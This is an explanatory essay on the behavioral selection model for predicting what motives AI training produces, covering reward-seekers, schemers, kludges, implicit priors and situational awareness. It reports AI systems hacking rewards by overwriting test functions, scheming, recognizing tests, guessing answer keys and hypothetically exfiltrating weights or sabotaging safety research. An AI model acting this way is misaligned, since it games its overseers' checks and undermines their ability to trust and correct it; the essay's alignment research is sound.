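# The behavioral selection model of AI motivation and its assumption of perfect situational awareness

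## Why is it hard to tell what a trained AI wants?

The behavioral selection model is a method for predicting what an AI will want after training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed it in December 2025. Its core idea is that training acts on behavior, so the motives that take hold in an AI tend to be those that lead it to act in ways training rewards. Here, an AI "wants" something if it tends to choose the actions it believes will bring that thing about. This does not imply that the AI has feelings or a single long-term goal. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that the AI knows the consequences of its actions, and its predictions depend heavily on that assumption. Such a model is needed because the way developers train AIs reveals little about their motives.

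### How training works

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The documents include machine learning research papers, accounts of how companies test their models, and fiction about machines with plans of their own. The model therefore already has concepts such as "reward" and "test" when the later stages begin.

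Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it tasks, let it act, and have a grader score the result. The grader may be a set of test cases, a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), another AI or a person. The score is called the reward. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, gives the example of an AI that learns to write software and earns reward based on how efficiently the code runs, whether a compiler or a reviewer finds bugs, and how well people rate its style.

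An episode is all the actions that share one reward. It is often, but not always, a single transcript, such as one in which a coding agent reads a bug report, edits some files, runs the program and stops. Mallen points out in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that developers may train an AI to look for mistakes in its own work and reward the checking separately, which makes the checking its own episode.

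In the most basic form of reinforcement learning for such models, the policy-gradient method, the algorithm uses the reward as follows. At each step the model gives every possible action a probability, and the computer draws one action accordingly. When the episode ends, the algorithm changes the weights by

Δθ = α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for a small step size, R for the reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the model gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the actions less likely.

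Developers usually subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward first. If a model attempts the same bug four times and receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm strengthens the actions in the two successful attempts with a factor of +0.5 and weakens those in the failures with a factor of −0.5. When rewards arrive at several points in an episode, the factor for each action is its return, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones usually counting for less. But Mallen notes that the standard practice with language models is to give a single reward at the end, so every action in the episode gets the same factor. One successful attempt therefore strengthens a pointless comment in the code as much as the line that fixed the bug, and the difference between them emerges only over many episodes.

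R appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The number normally goes to the training algorithm, and the model doesn't see it. The model may see related information, such as the output of tests it has run or a prompt describing how its work will be graded, but it isn't told at the end of the episode that it earned 0.9. The essay *Demand characteristics* compares this to dopamine, which reinforces people's behavior whether or not they understand the neurochemistry.

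### The same behavior from different motives

Suppose a coding agent in training is asked to repair a program that converts dates from one format to another. Three of the program's twenty tests fail. The agent finds the error, corrects it, reruns the tests and stops when all twenty pass. It earns full reward.

The agent may have done this because it wants to please the user, who needs a working program. It may want a high score from whatever is judging the work. It may have a habit of editing code until failing tests pass, without any further goal. Or it may want to be deployed, meaning put to useful work inside or outside the company that made it, and treat good training results as a way to achieve that. All four agents earn the same reward, and the policy-gradient formula includes the actions and the reward but not the agent's motive. Because the update strengthens whatever inside the network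 made those actions likely, training may reinforce whichever motive each agent already had.

The four motives lead to different behavior when circumstances change. The table shows roughly how, for agents with one clear motive each. Real systems are likely to have a mix of motives, and may want different things in different contexts.

| What drives the agent | One test demands a wrong answer | There are no tests | Developers credibly offer a high mark for sabotaging the program |
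|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | Reports the faulty test | Checks the program some other way | Declines |
| A high mark | Makes the test pass if it expects the grader to count it | Does what it expects a judge to like | Accepts |
| Habit | Makes the test pass | Has no cue to act on and may stop early | Probably carries on as usual |
| Being deployed | Does whatever makes its release more likely | Tries to look fit for release | Declines, because accepting would count against its release |

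If nearly all the tests in training are correct and nobody makes strange offers, developers will see only cases where the agents agree. Turner (2022) makes the general point in *Reward is not the optimization target*: if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal happens to be the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

Researchers have produced such mix-ups in small settings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes another game, in which agents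 collected keys to open boxes. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agents kept efficiently gathering keys they had no use for.

Ngo and his co-authors use the second case to separate two ways an AI can fail in a new situation. It may become incompetent, or it may remain competent and pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Better planning helps with incompetence, but it can make an unintended goal worse because the AI pursues it more effectively. This is the main reason to care about an AI's motives. A developer who knows only that the coding agent repairs programs well in training cannot predict what a more skillful version will do when the tests are gone.

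### Reward hacking is not a motive

The faulty test, in the first column of cases in the table, relates to reward hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the developers did not intend. It happens because graders measure stand-ins for what people care about. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists passing unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program) as a stand-in for working code. An agent can pass these tests without writing working code by putting the expected answers straight into the program or editing the test file. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark around these two tricks.

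A model can learn to do this without being instructed to. *Steering RL Training* rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems in a setting where it could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model learned to overwrite the function in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained model hacked 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

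Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that reward hacking and reward-seeking are independent. He uses "reward-seeking" broadly, for any model that reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer, whether or not it ultimately wants reward. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could hardcode the answers to some tests, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write an honest solution. This is the behavior the developers wanted, but it would change if the model stopped expecting a careful grader.

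### Other sources of evidence

Besides looking at training rewards, developers can run separate tests before release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) stresses that every such test assumes a model's behavior under test is informative about its behavior in deployment. The paper reproduces an early example from Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognized that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. Its good behavior in that test is weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't think it was being tested.

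Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is often useful, and sometimes a model explicitly writes that it is thinking about its grader. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that the written reasoning often does not match the final action cleanly. Even an explicit sentence about earning reward is ambiguous, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may want the reward for the sake of something else.

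The most encouraging evidence comes from inspecting models more closely. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. Three teams found it, using tools that included analysis of the model's internal activity and searches through its training data. This shows that a model's motives can be discovered, but the researchers had planted a single objective for the teams to find, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that there is one.

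### What the AI knows about its own situation

An AI's motives can guide its behavior only through its beliefs. An AI that wants to be deployed will act on that wish during training only if it knows that deployment exists, that developers decide on it, and that the present task may influence their decision. Researchers call this kind of knowledge situational awareness. It includes knowing what the AI is, how developers train and judge it, and what context it is currently in. The term does not imply that the AI is conscious.

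Situational awareness is different from both general capability and knowledge of relevant facts. A model might prove a difficult theorem without being able to tell whether the request came from a customer or a training exercise. Cotra observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had plainly absorbed the facts that language models exist and that a company called OpenAI makes them, yet could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. She described situational awareness as a spectrum. The simple programs that control minor characters in video games are near the bottom. A dog that knows it can steal food more safely when nobody is watching is much higher, and a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades is higher still. Cotra expected powerful AIs to surpass the student.

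Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that capability and situational awareness tend to rise together. One reason is that situational awareness helps an AI perform well in training. Ngo and colleagues point out that an AI will follow requests better if it understands what people usually want from a machine learning system, and will choose better between courses of action if it knows the limits of its own abilities. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind the OpenAI and Apollo study, more situationally aware models can also more readily discover the strategy of tracking what a grader rewards, even without additional reinforcement learning.

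An AI can be well informed about one part of its situation and badly informed about another. It can learn general facts about how companies train models from its pretraining text, but it has to infer from the available clues whether a given conversation is training, a test or real work.

### Earlier positions

The current debate about what such training produces dates from 2022, when Cotra argued that an AI with high situational awareness would come to "play the training game": it would appear safe at all times, while deceiving its human overseers whenever their errors of judgment would lead them to reward deception. Ngo and colleagues described a similar danger, situationally aware reward hacking, in which an AI behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the grading only where it predicts that nobody will notice. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith divided the AIs that play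 the training game by their motives. Some would want reward on the episode for its own sake, while others, the schemers, would perform well in order to gain power later. He put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware AI somewhat more capable than humans. Turner had already disputed a common premise in such discussions, that an AI trained on reward will naturally come to want it. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting away trash will mostly become more inclined to put away trash.

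Mallen and Shlegeris offered the behavioral selection model as a common frame for these views. An AI that wants reward, a schemer and an AI with many useful habits could each behave in training in ways that reinforcement learning strengthens. Their method is to trace, on a diagram of causes and effects, how far the behavior produced by a candidate motive would cause that motive to be strengthened. This requires predicting what an AI with that motive would do, and the simplest prediction assumes that the AI knows what its actions will lead to.

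## How does the behavioral selection model predict an AI's motivations?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris predict an AI's motivations from two factors. The first is how strongly training reinforces the behavior that a motivation produces. The second is everything else that makes the motivation more or less likely to arise, which they call the implicit prior. This resembles Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability (the prior) and revises it in light of evidence, with reward serving as the evidence.

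### Cognitive patterns, influence and selection

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A pattern may be active only in some contexts, as in Turner's trash example, where the agent reaches out whenever it detects trash near the center of its view. A motivation, or X-seeker, is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to an outcome X. X can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

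A pattern's influence is how far it is responsible for what the AI does. In principle, a researcher could measure this by removing the pattern from the network, for example by setting some weights to zero, and comparing the AI's action probabilities with and without it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest doing so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

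influence in a context = Σₐ P₀(a) · log [P₀(a) / P(a)]

Here P(a) is the probability the intact AI assigns to action a, and P₀(a) is the probability after the pattern is removed. The result is zero if the removal changes nothing.

Suppose a coding agent has a habit of rerunning the tests after each edit. It reruns them 90% of the time, but without the habit it would do so 50% of the time. With natural logarithms, the habit's influence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If further training raises the 90% to 99% and the 50% doesn't change, the influence grows to about 1.61. In a conversation about cooking, the habit is inactive and its influence is zero. A pattern is highly influential if it shifts the probabilities a lot in many contexts.

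Selection is any process by which patterns gain or lose influence. The main example is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever in the network favored the rewarded actions. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the KL measure only as an illustration, and the rest of their argument does not depend on an exact number. They caution that setting some weights to zero may not correspond to removing anything meaningful.

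### Placing a motivation on the causal graph

To work out which patterns gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow means "helps to cause". Their example is a coding agent whose reward on each episode is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward on the episode → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

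"Influence in deployment" means the influence that the pattern that chose the actions has once the AI is deployed. Paperclips are a common example in AI safety of an arbitrary long-term goal. Some of the tests are wrong, but passing them adds as much reward as passing correct ones.

The full method first predicts the actions a pattern would choose, then follows the graph's arrows to see how much those actions cause the pattern to have influence in deployment. The second step can get complicated, but there is a shortcut for motivations. If an AI is motivated to get X and is good at getting it, X will go up, and so will at least some of X's causes, because the AI can affect X only through them. The motivation is fit if influence in deployment also goes up as a result. For example, an AI that wants paperclips in the distant future does well by this standard, because influence in deployment is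 one of the causes of those paperclips. The shortcut avoids having to list what the AI would do in each episode, but it assumes that the AI understands the graph about as well as the person who drew it.

The fitness of a motivation to pursue X sometimes depends on how the AI pursues X, and therefore on what the AI is able to do. Suppose the training system also writes each reward into a log file that the training algorithm never reads, and an AI wants the logged number to be high. If the AI can edit the file, it can raise the number without doing anything that training reinforces, so the motivation gains no influence from the edit. If it can't edit the file, its best option may be to pass the tests. Passing raises both the logged number and the reward that the algorithm uses, which makes the motivation fit.

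Mallen and Shlegeris summarize the rule as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". For instance, an AI that wants developers to praise it will usually gain influence, because developers tend to praise the AIs they go on to use. But the correlation has to hold when the AI acts on it. Logged reward and real reward, for example, match perfectly at first, but they stop matching if someone tampers with the log.

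### Which motivations are maximally fit?

Some motivations are only partly fit. An AI that only wants to pass the correct tests will earn a good deal of reward, but it would earn more by also passing the incorrect tests and raising its reward-model score. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motivations that earn all the available reward on this graph.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it. The reward-seeker is the simplest case. Actions lead to influence only through reward here, so an AI that maximizes its reward also maximizes its own influence. An influence-seeker wants its own cognitive pattern to keep shaping behavior, so it would decline a credible offer of high reward for sabotage, like the coding agent that wanted to be deployed. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then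 try to train the tendency away.

A reward-seeker's behavior in deployment is less clear, because there may be no reward to seek. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act on the chance that it is still in training, and they note that companies may keep training AIs during deployment. They therefore don't regard fitness-seekers as safe, but do regard them as in some sense more controllable than schemers.

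Schemers pursue influence as a means to something else they want, such as paperclips. A schemer can act just like a reward-seeker in training, but in deployment it will probably try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. On the simplified graph, a schemer can get paperclips only through selection, but a real one might also copy its weights out of the company's control, make a deal with the developers or deliberately do poor safety research. These options can reduce its influence, so real schemers may be somewhat less fit than the graph implies. A schemer can also have different goals in different contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that rarely schemes but has done so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. They add that the model may care about both values in both contexts.

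Kludges are collections of narrower drives and habits that together earn full reward. For the coding agent, a kludge might combine a drive to pass correct tests, a drive to pass incorrect tests and a drive to write what the reward model scores highly. Some parts rarely matter, such as the drive to pass incorrect tests when all the tests are correct. Other parts exist only in certain contexts. For example, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chat. A part can also be a rule about actions that isn't aimed at any outcome. What an AI with a kludge does in deployment depends heavily on the kludge's parts. Some combinations would lead the AI to seize power if it could, while others would lead it to behave much as it did in training.

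Training may not produce very piecemeal kludges, because it can strengthen a general motivation in every new environment but a narrow habit in only one. Suppose an agent with habits suited to software tests starts training on a new task, where a person grades written reports. None of its habits fit the task, but it may know well what the person will reward. Whatever in the network acts on that knowledge earns reward, so training strengthens it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with pretraining, in which language models mostly learn patterns that help predict many texts rather than simply memorizing each one. The argument is weaker if training has little variety. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, the AI might develop one drive for each function and never need anything more general.

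### Why the intended motivations are less fit

Developers today mostly want an AI that follows instructions, while older discussions often described one that independently does whatever is best for its developers in the long run. Training pushes against either motivation if conflicting behavior sometimes earns more reward, such as when disobeying an instruction earns more than obeying it. The strength of the push depends on how often this happens and how much extra reward the conflicting behavior earns. Mallen and Shlegeris expect good reward functions to become harder to write as companies train on more difficult tasks.

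Developers can address this problem by repairing the reward, for example by removing incorrect tests, or by changing the instructions to match what the reward already encourages, a technique called inoculation prompting. If a training prompt permits the agent to make the tests pass by any means, hardcoding an answer no longer counts as disobedience, so rewarding it doesn't select against the motive of following instructions.

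A motivation with slightly less than the maximum fitness can keep a large share of the influence on an AI's behavior, because training rarely runs until behavior is optimal. An AI might also be driven mainly by the intended motivation, with a small patchwork of other drives that take over in the few situations where the intended one earns less reward.

### Implicit priors

Fitness alone does not determine which motivation an AI will have, because very different motivations can be equally fit. The prediction also depends on the implicit prior, which Mallen and Shlegeris use as a catch-all term for several unrelated considerations.

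Pretraining is the most visible of them in current systems. Even after reinforcement learning, language models still behave in many ways like the text they learned from. Many probably finish training without learning some reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them and the policy-gradient update can strengthen only actions that the AI takes. Pretraining may also make intended motivations more likely from the start, since developers describe the desired character at length in training documents. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of pretraining text to matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning.

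Simplicity might favor fitness-seeking and scheming over kludges, because one general motivation can cover every context and may take fewer parameters to store. It might also favor schemers in particular, because almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so training could pick a very simple one. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal would save. He assumed that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million parameters per concept. But a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, to understand what its trainers want. A simpler goal would therefore save parameters only in pointing the AI's motivation at one concept it already has instead of another. Carlsmith guessed that this saving could be as small as 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth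 of the model.

Appeals to simplicity can also hide an assumption, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues about the related debate over why deep learning works. Classical learning theory has theorems that link the simplicity of a whole class of models to good performance on new data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of individual networks, and no such theorem supports them. Anyone who predicts an AI's motives from simplicity similarly needs to say which measure of simplicity they mean and show that training responds to it.

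Speed tends to count against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its distant goal. A reward-seeker can skip that step. Carlsmith imagined a network that can perform 10,000 computing steps in sequence for each input. Ten steps of extra reasoning would use 0.1% of them, and he thought this disadvantage was probably larger than any advantage from a simpler goal. He called the calculation hazy and noted that it may not apply to models with a memory, which could reach the conclusion once and store it. Speed might also favor kludges over both schemers and fitness-seekers, because a habit needs even less reasoning.

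A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that speed isn't a prior, because if slow thinking lowers reward, selection on behavior already accounts for it. Mallen agreed that this is true of some forms of speed pressure, such as a penalty on long answers. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces each piece of text, regardless of the reward. Carlsmith makes the same distinction between properties that matter because they contribute to reward and extra criteria that training may favor on top of reward, which avoids counting one advantage twice.

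Something an AI pursues as a means can also become an end. A schemer may never have occasion in training to do anything except earn reward. If so, the machinery that connects reward to its long-term goal goes unused and could gradually disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Carlsmith makes a related comparison between two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a payment at the end and the other out of love for bricks. He suspects that the second would stack better, though he gives the argument little weight.

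The last and most disputed prior comes from counting arguments. Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, while reward-seeking requires one fairly specific goal, so there are in some sense far more possible schemers than reward-seekers. The first of the two objections below concerns this prior.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how selection and priors combine. A coding agent earns one point for each of ten tests it passes, two of which are wrong, and up to 5 more points from a reward model. An agent with the intended motivation passes the eight correct tests, reports the other two as faulty, and gets 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 12. A kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer each pass all ten tests and get the full 5 points, for a total of 15.

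Let the intended motivation begin with 90% of the influence, the kludge with 6%, the reward-seeker with 3% and the schemer with 1%. Training makes 100 updates with a step size of 0.01, and multiplies each starting weight by

exp(0.01 × 100 × reward advantage)

The reward advantage is the number of points earned above the honest agent's 12. The intended motivation has an advantage of 0, so its weight doesn't change. The others have an advantage of 3, which multiplies their weights by e³, or about 20.1. Dividing each new weight by the total of 2.91 gives the final shares.

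| Motivation | Starting share | Reward | Weight after training | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 12 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Kludge | 6% | 15 | 1.21 | 41% |
| Reward-seeker | 3% | 15 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Schemer | 1% | 15 | 0.20 | 7% |

The two wrong tests and one point from the reward model cut the intended motivation's share from 90% to 31%. But selection didn't change the ratios between the other three motivations' shares, which depend entirely on the priors. The kludge started with twice the reward-seeker's share and six times the schemer's, and it ended with the same ratios.

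After 200 updates, the intended motivation falls to about 2%, but the ratio among the others is still six to three to one. Only a difference in reward can change that ratio, though a small one may be enough. If the schemer's extra reasoning lowers its reward by a tenth of a point per episode, its weight relative to the reward-seeker falls by about 10% over 100 updates and about 63% over 1,000. Fixing one of the two wrong tests would leave the intended motivation with 55% after 100 updates instead of 31%.

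The exponential in the example has a basis in theory. When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which they measure by KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal result of such training is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, r(x) is the reward for that output, β sets the strength of the penalty (β = 1 in the example), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof for agents that take many steps. Two outputs with equal reward keep their original odds, as the kludge and the schemer did.

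The formula describes outputs, though, and applying it to motivations is a simplification because a real network does not hold four complete motivations with a weight attached to each. Mallen and Shlegeris also say that their comparison with Bayesian inference is inexact. Enough reinforcement learning will outweigh the habits an AI picked up in pretraining, as enough evidence outweighs a prior, but the tendency of means to turn into ends continues throughout training. Mallen and Shlegeris set aside path dependence, the possibility that what an AI learns early determines what it can learn later.

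They do conclude from the comparison that people should not expect an AI to have whichever motivation gained most from training. In the example, the intended motivation gained nothing but still has nearly a third of the influence.

### Do counting arguments tell us anything?

One commenter on the post objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on an account of what neural networks tend to learn. The best-known case for this view is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which constructs a parallel argument about generalization. Many more functions fit a set of training examples but fail on new ones than fit the examples and also generalize. A counting argument would therefore imply that a trained network should almost always fail on new examples, which everyone knows is false.

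Belrose and Pope consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of those functions get even half of the remaining problems right, yet the network generalized. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the examples, and they see no better reason to think it draws at random from the possible goals. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

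A forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), makes a related point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from anywhere in the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Similarly, the proportion of possible AIs that are schemers depends on whether one counts goals, settings of the weights or something else.

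Defenders of counting reply that the overfitting argument should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because training adjusts weights. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count doesn't predict that networks fail to generalize. Research reviewed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) provides good evidence that randomly chosen weights are strongly skewed toward simple functions. The paper also estimates how well small image classifiers would do on new images if their weights were picked at random from all those that fit the training images perfectly. Networks trained in the usual way did better, but their advantage generally shrank as the number of training images grew from 30 to 600. Much of the ability to generalize therefore seems to come from the network's design, with the training method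 mattering most when data are scarce.

This defends counting as a method, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. Nobody has worked out how much of the weighted total belongs to networks that scheme, and image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters provide little guidance. Carlsmith doubts the strict version of the argument. He points out that a town having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little evidence of where Bob eats, since Bob may prefer Mexican food. Even enormous ratios may not matter much. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run has far more. Carlsmith still accepts a "hazy" version of the argument, on which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

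The evidence supports little more than the hazy version. In the worked example, that version might justify giving the schemer some starting share, but it doesn't determine whether the share should be 1% or 30%. The objection does not affect the other half of the model. The schemer in the example earned 15 points through its behavior, regardless of how many other schemers there might have been.

### Is "motivation" too broad a term?

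Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of motivation is broad enough to describe anything an AI does. Whatever an AI does in a given context, one can describe it as seeking to take that action in that context. A theory that fits every possible behavior would not predict which behavior to expect.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a stronger form of this worry in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal, partly because goals can be divided endlessly. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Observers must choose which goals to consider before they can test for them, and that choice affects what they find.

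Mallen and Shlegeris find their broad definition useful because it lets them treat an AI's long-term plans and its small habits in the same terms. For them, describing an AI as having a motivation is a way to predict what it will do, and some descriptions are better than others because they predict more. They do not claim that an AI contains a distinct part that works like a motive.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how to quantify this. The method predicts how an agent with a candidate goal would act at various levels of competence, with its choices otherwise as random as possible. It then measures how much better the best of these predictions fits the real behavior than pure chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The expected log probability of its choices is −0.50 if we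 assume it wants cheese and −0.69 if we assume it chooses at random. The difference, 0.19, measures how strongly the mouse's behavior is directed at the cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

This method answers the objection that every description of an AI is as good as any other. A list of everything an AI has done fits its past behavior perfectly but doesn't predict what it will do in a situation that isn't on the list. "It wants high reward" does predict this, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. The method does not remove the problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, because two goals that would lead to the same actions in every situation researchers have tried will receive the same score. To tell such goals apart, researchers need situations in which the goals would lead to different actions, and these can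 be easy to create. In the video game where an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels produced an agent that went for the coin.

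## What does the model assume about an AI's knowledge and planning, and do current systems fit?

Mallen and Shlegeris state their assumption only near the end of their post, under corrections to the basic model. They write that they have mostly assumed until then that AIs know the consequences of their actions well and make good decisions in pursuit of their motivations. They add that this "might be fairly untrue", particularly for earlier and narrower AIs.

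To predict what an X-seeker will do, one has to know what it believes will lead to X. Those beliefs could be modeled with a second causal graph, but the model uses the same graph for what the AI's actions cause and what the AI thinks they cause. In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris consider this a reasonable approximation to the extent that the AI is capable and situationally aware.

They don't put this in symbols, but it is easy to do. Let G be the graph of real consequences and B the graph that the AI believes in. An X-seeker that optimizes as hard as it can takes the action with the highest expected X according to its own beliefs:

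a* = argmaxₐ E_B[X | do(a)]

How much influence the motivation gains depends on the other graph:

fitness = E_G[influence | do(a*)]

The assumption is that B = G and that the AI actually finds a*.

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when the graphs differ. A coding agent that wants reward faces a faulty test. Hardcoding the wrong answer would earn 1 point, and in reality nobody checks how the agent passed. But the agent believes there is a 30% chance that a reviewer will notice and that it will lose 3 points. By its estimate, hardcoding is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it reports the faulty test instead. Someone who used G for both purposes would expect a reward-seeker to hardcode the answer, and might conclude from the agent's honesty that it isn't seeking reward.

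In a later clarification of the model, Mallen described an AI with "perfect strategic awareness" of what its actions imply. This is an idealized limit in which B and G match exactly and the AI always picks the best action available. Neither author claims that any real system reaches it.

### Five parts of the assumption

Good knowledge and good decisions involve several abilities, and an AI can have some without the others. Mallen and Shlegeris, for instance, expect capable AIs to know the general facts about their training and deployment, but think these AIs may struggle to tell which context they are in at a given moment. The table separates five abilities, using the coding agent as the example.

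| What the AI has to get right | Example | What it does in the model |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about training | Developers reinforce rewarded behavior and deploy models that do well | Gives a schemer a reason to perform well |
| Its present context | This bug report is a training task and not a customer's request | Determines which consequences the AI expects now |
| What the grader rewards | The grader counts the two wrong tests | Determines which actions a reward-seeker takes |
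| Planning and execution | It finds a change that passes every test and completes it | Justifies the shortcut that X goes up if the AI wants X |
| Its own motives | It edited the test file because it wanted a high mark | Lets the AI predict what it will do later, and report it |

The model relies less on self-knowledge than on its other assumptions about the AI. A habit or a desire for reward can drive an AI's actions even if the AI cannot describe it. Schemers and influence-seekers need more self-knowledge, because deployment helps a schemer only if the deployed AI still has the schemer's goal. Developers also depend on an AI's self-knowledge whenever they ask it why it did something.

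### General facts about training

Current models come close to the assumption here. GPT-3 could not consistently describe its own training, whereas recent models reason about graders unprompted. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic searched the training runs of Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, for episodes in which the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. A classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model's reasoning was of the form "the tests won't check this". In another 16%, it tried to guess the answer key. In one of these, it concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected 6 to be in the key. Such reasoning shows that the model knows its output will be compared with a standard.

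The main weakness is that much of a model's general knowledge is out of date by the time anyone uses it. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a Claude model assumed the year was 2025 and argued that its surroundings must be fake because the dates on the security certificates were wrong for that year. The environment gave the date as August 2026. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but the same argument would have led it to the same conclusion on the real internet.

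### Which context the AI is in

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected figures from Anthropic's audits of its own models. Investigators searched the models' internal activity for signs that a model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

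Each of those transcripts came from a test, so a model with perfect awareness would have recognized all of them. But a model may recognize a test and act as it would have anyway, so the 43% does not measure how often the model recognized tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

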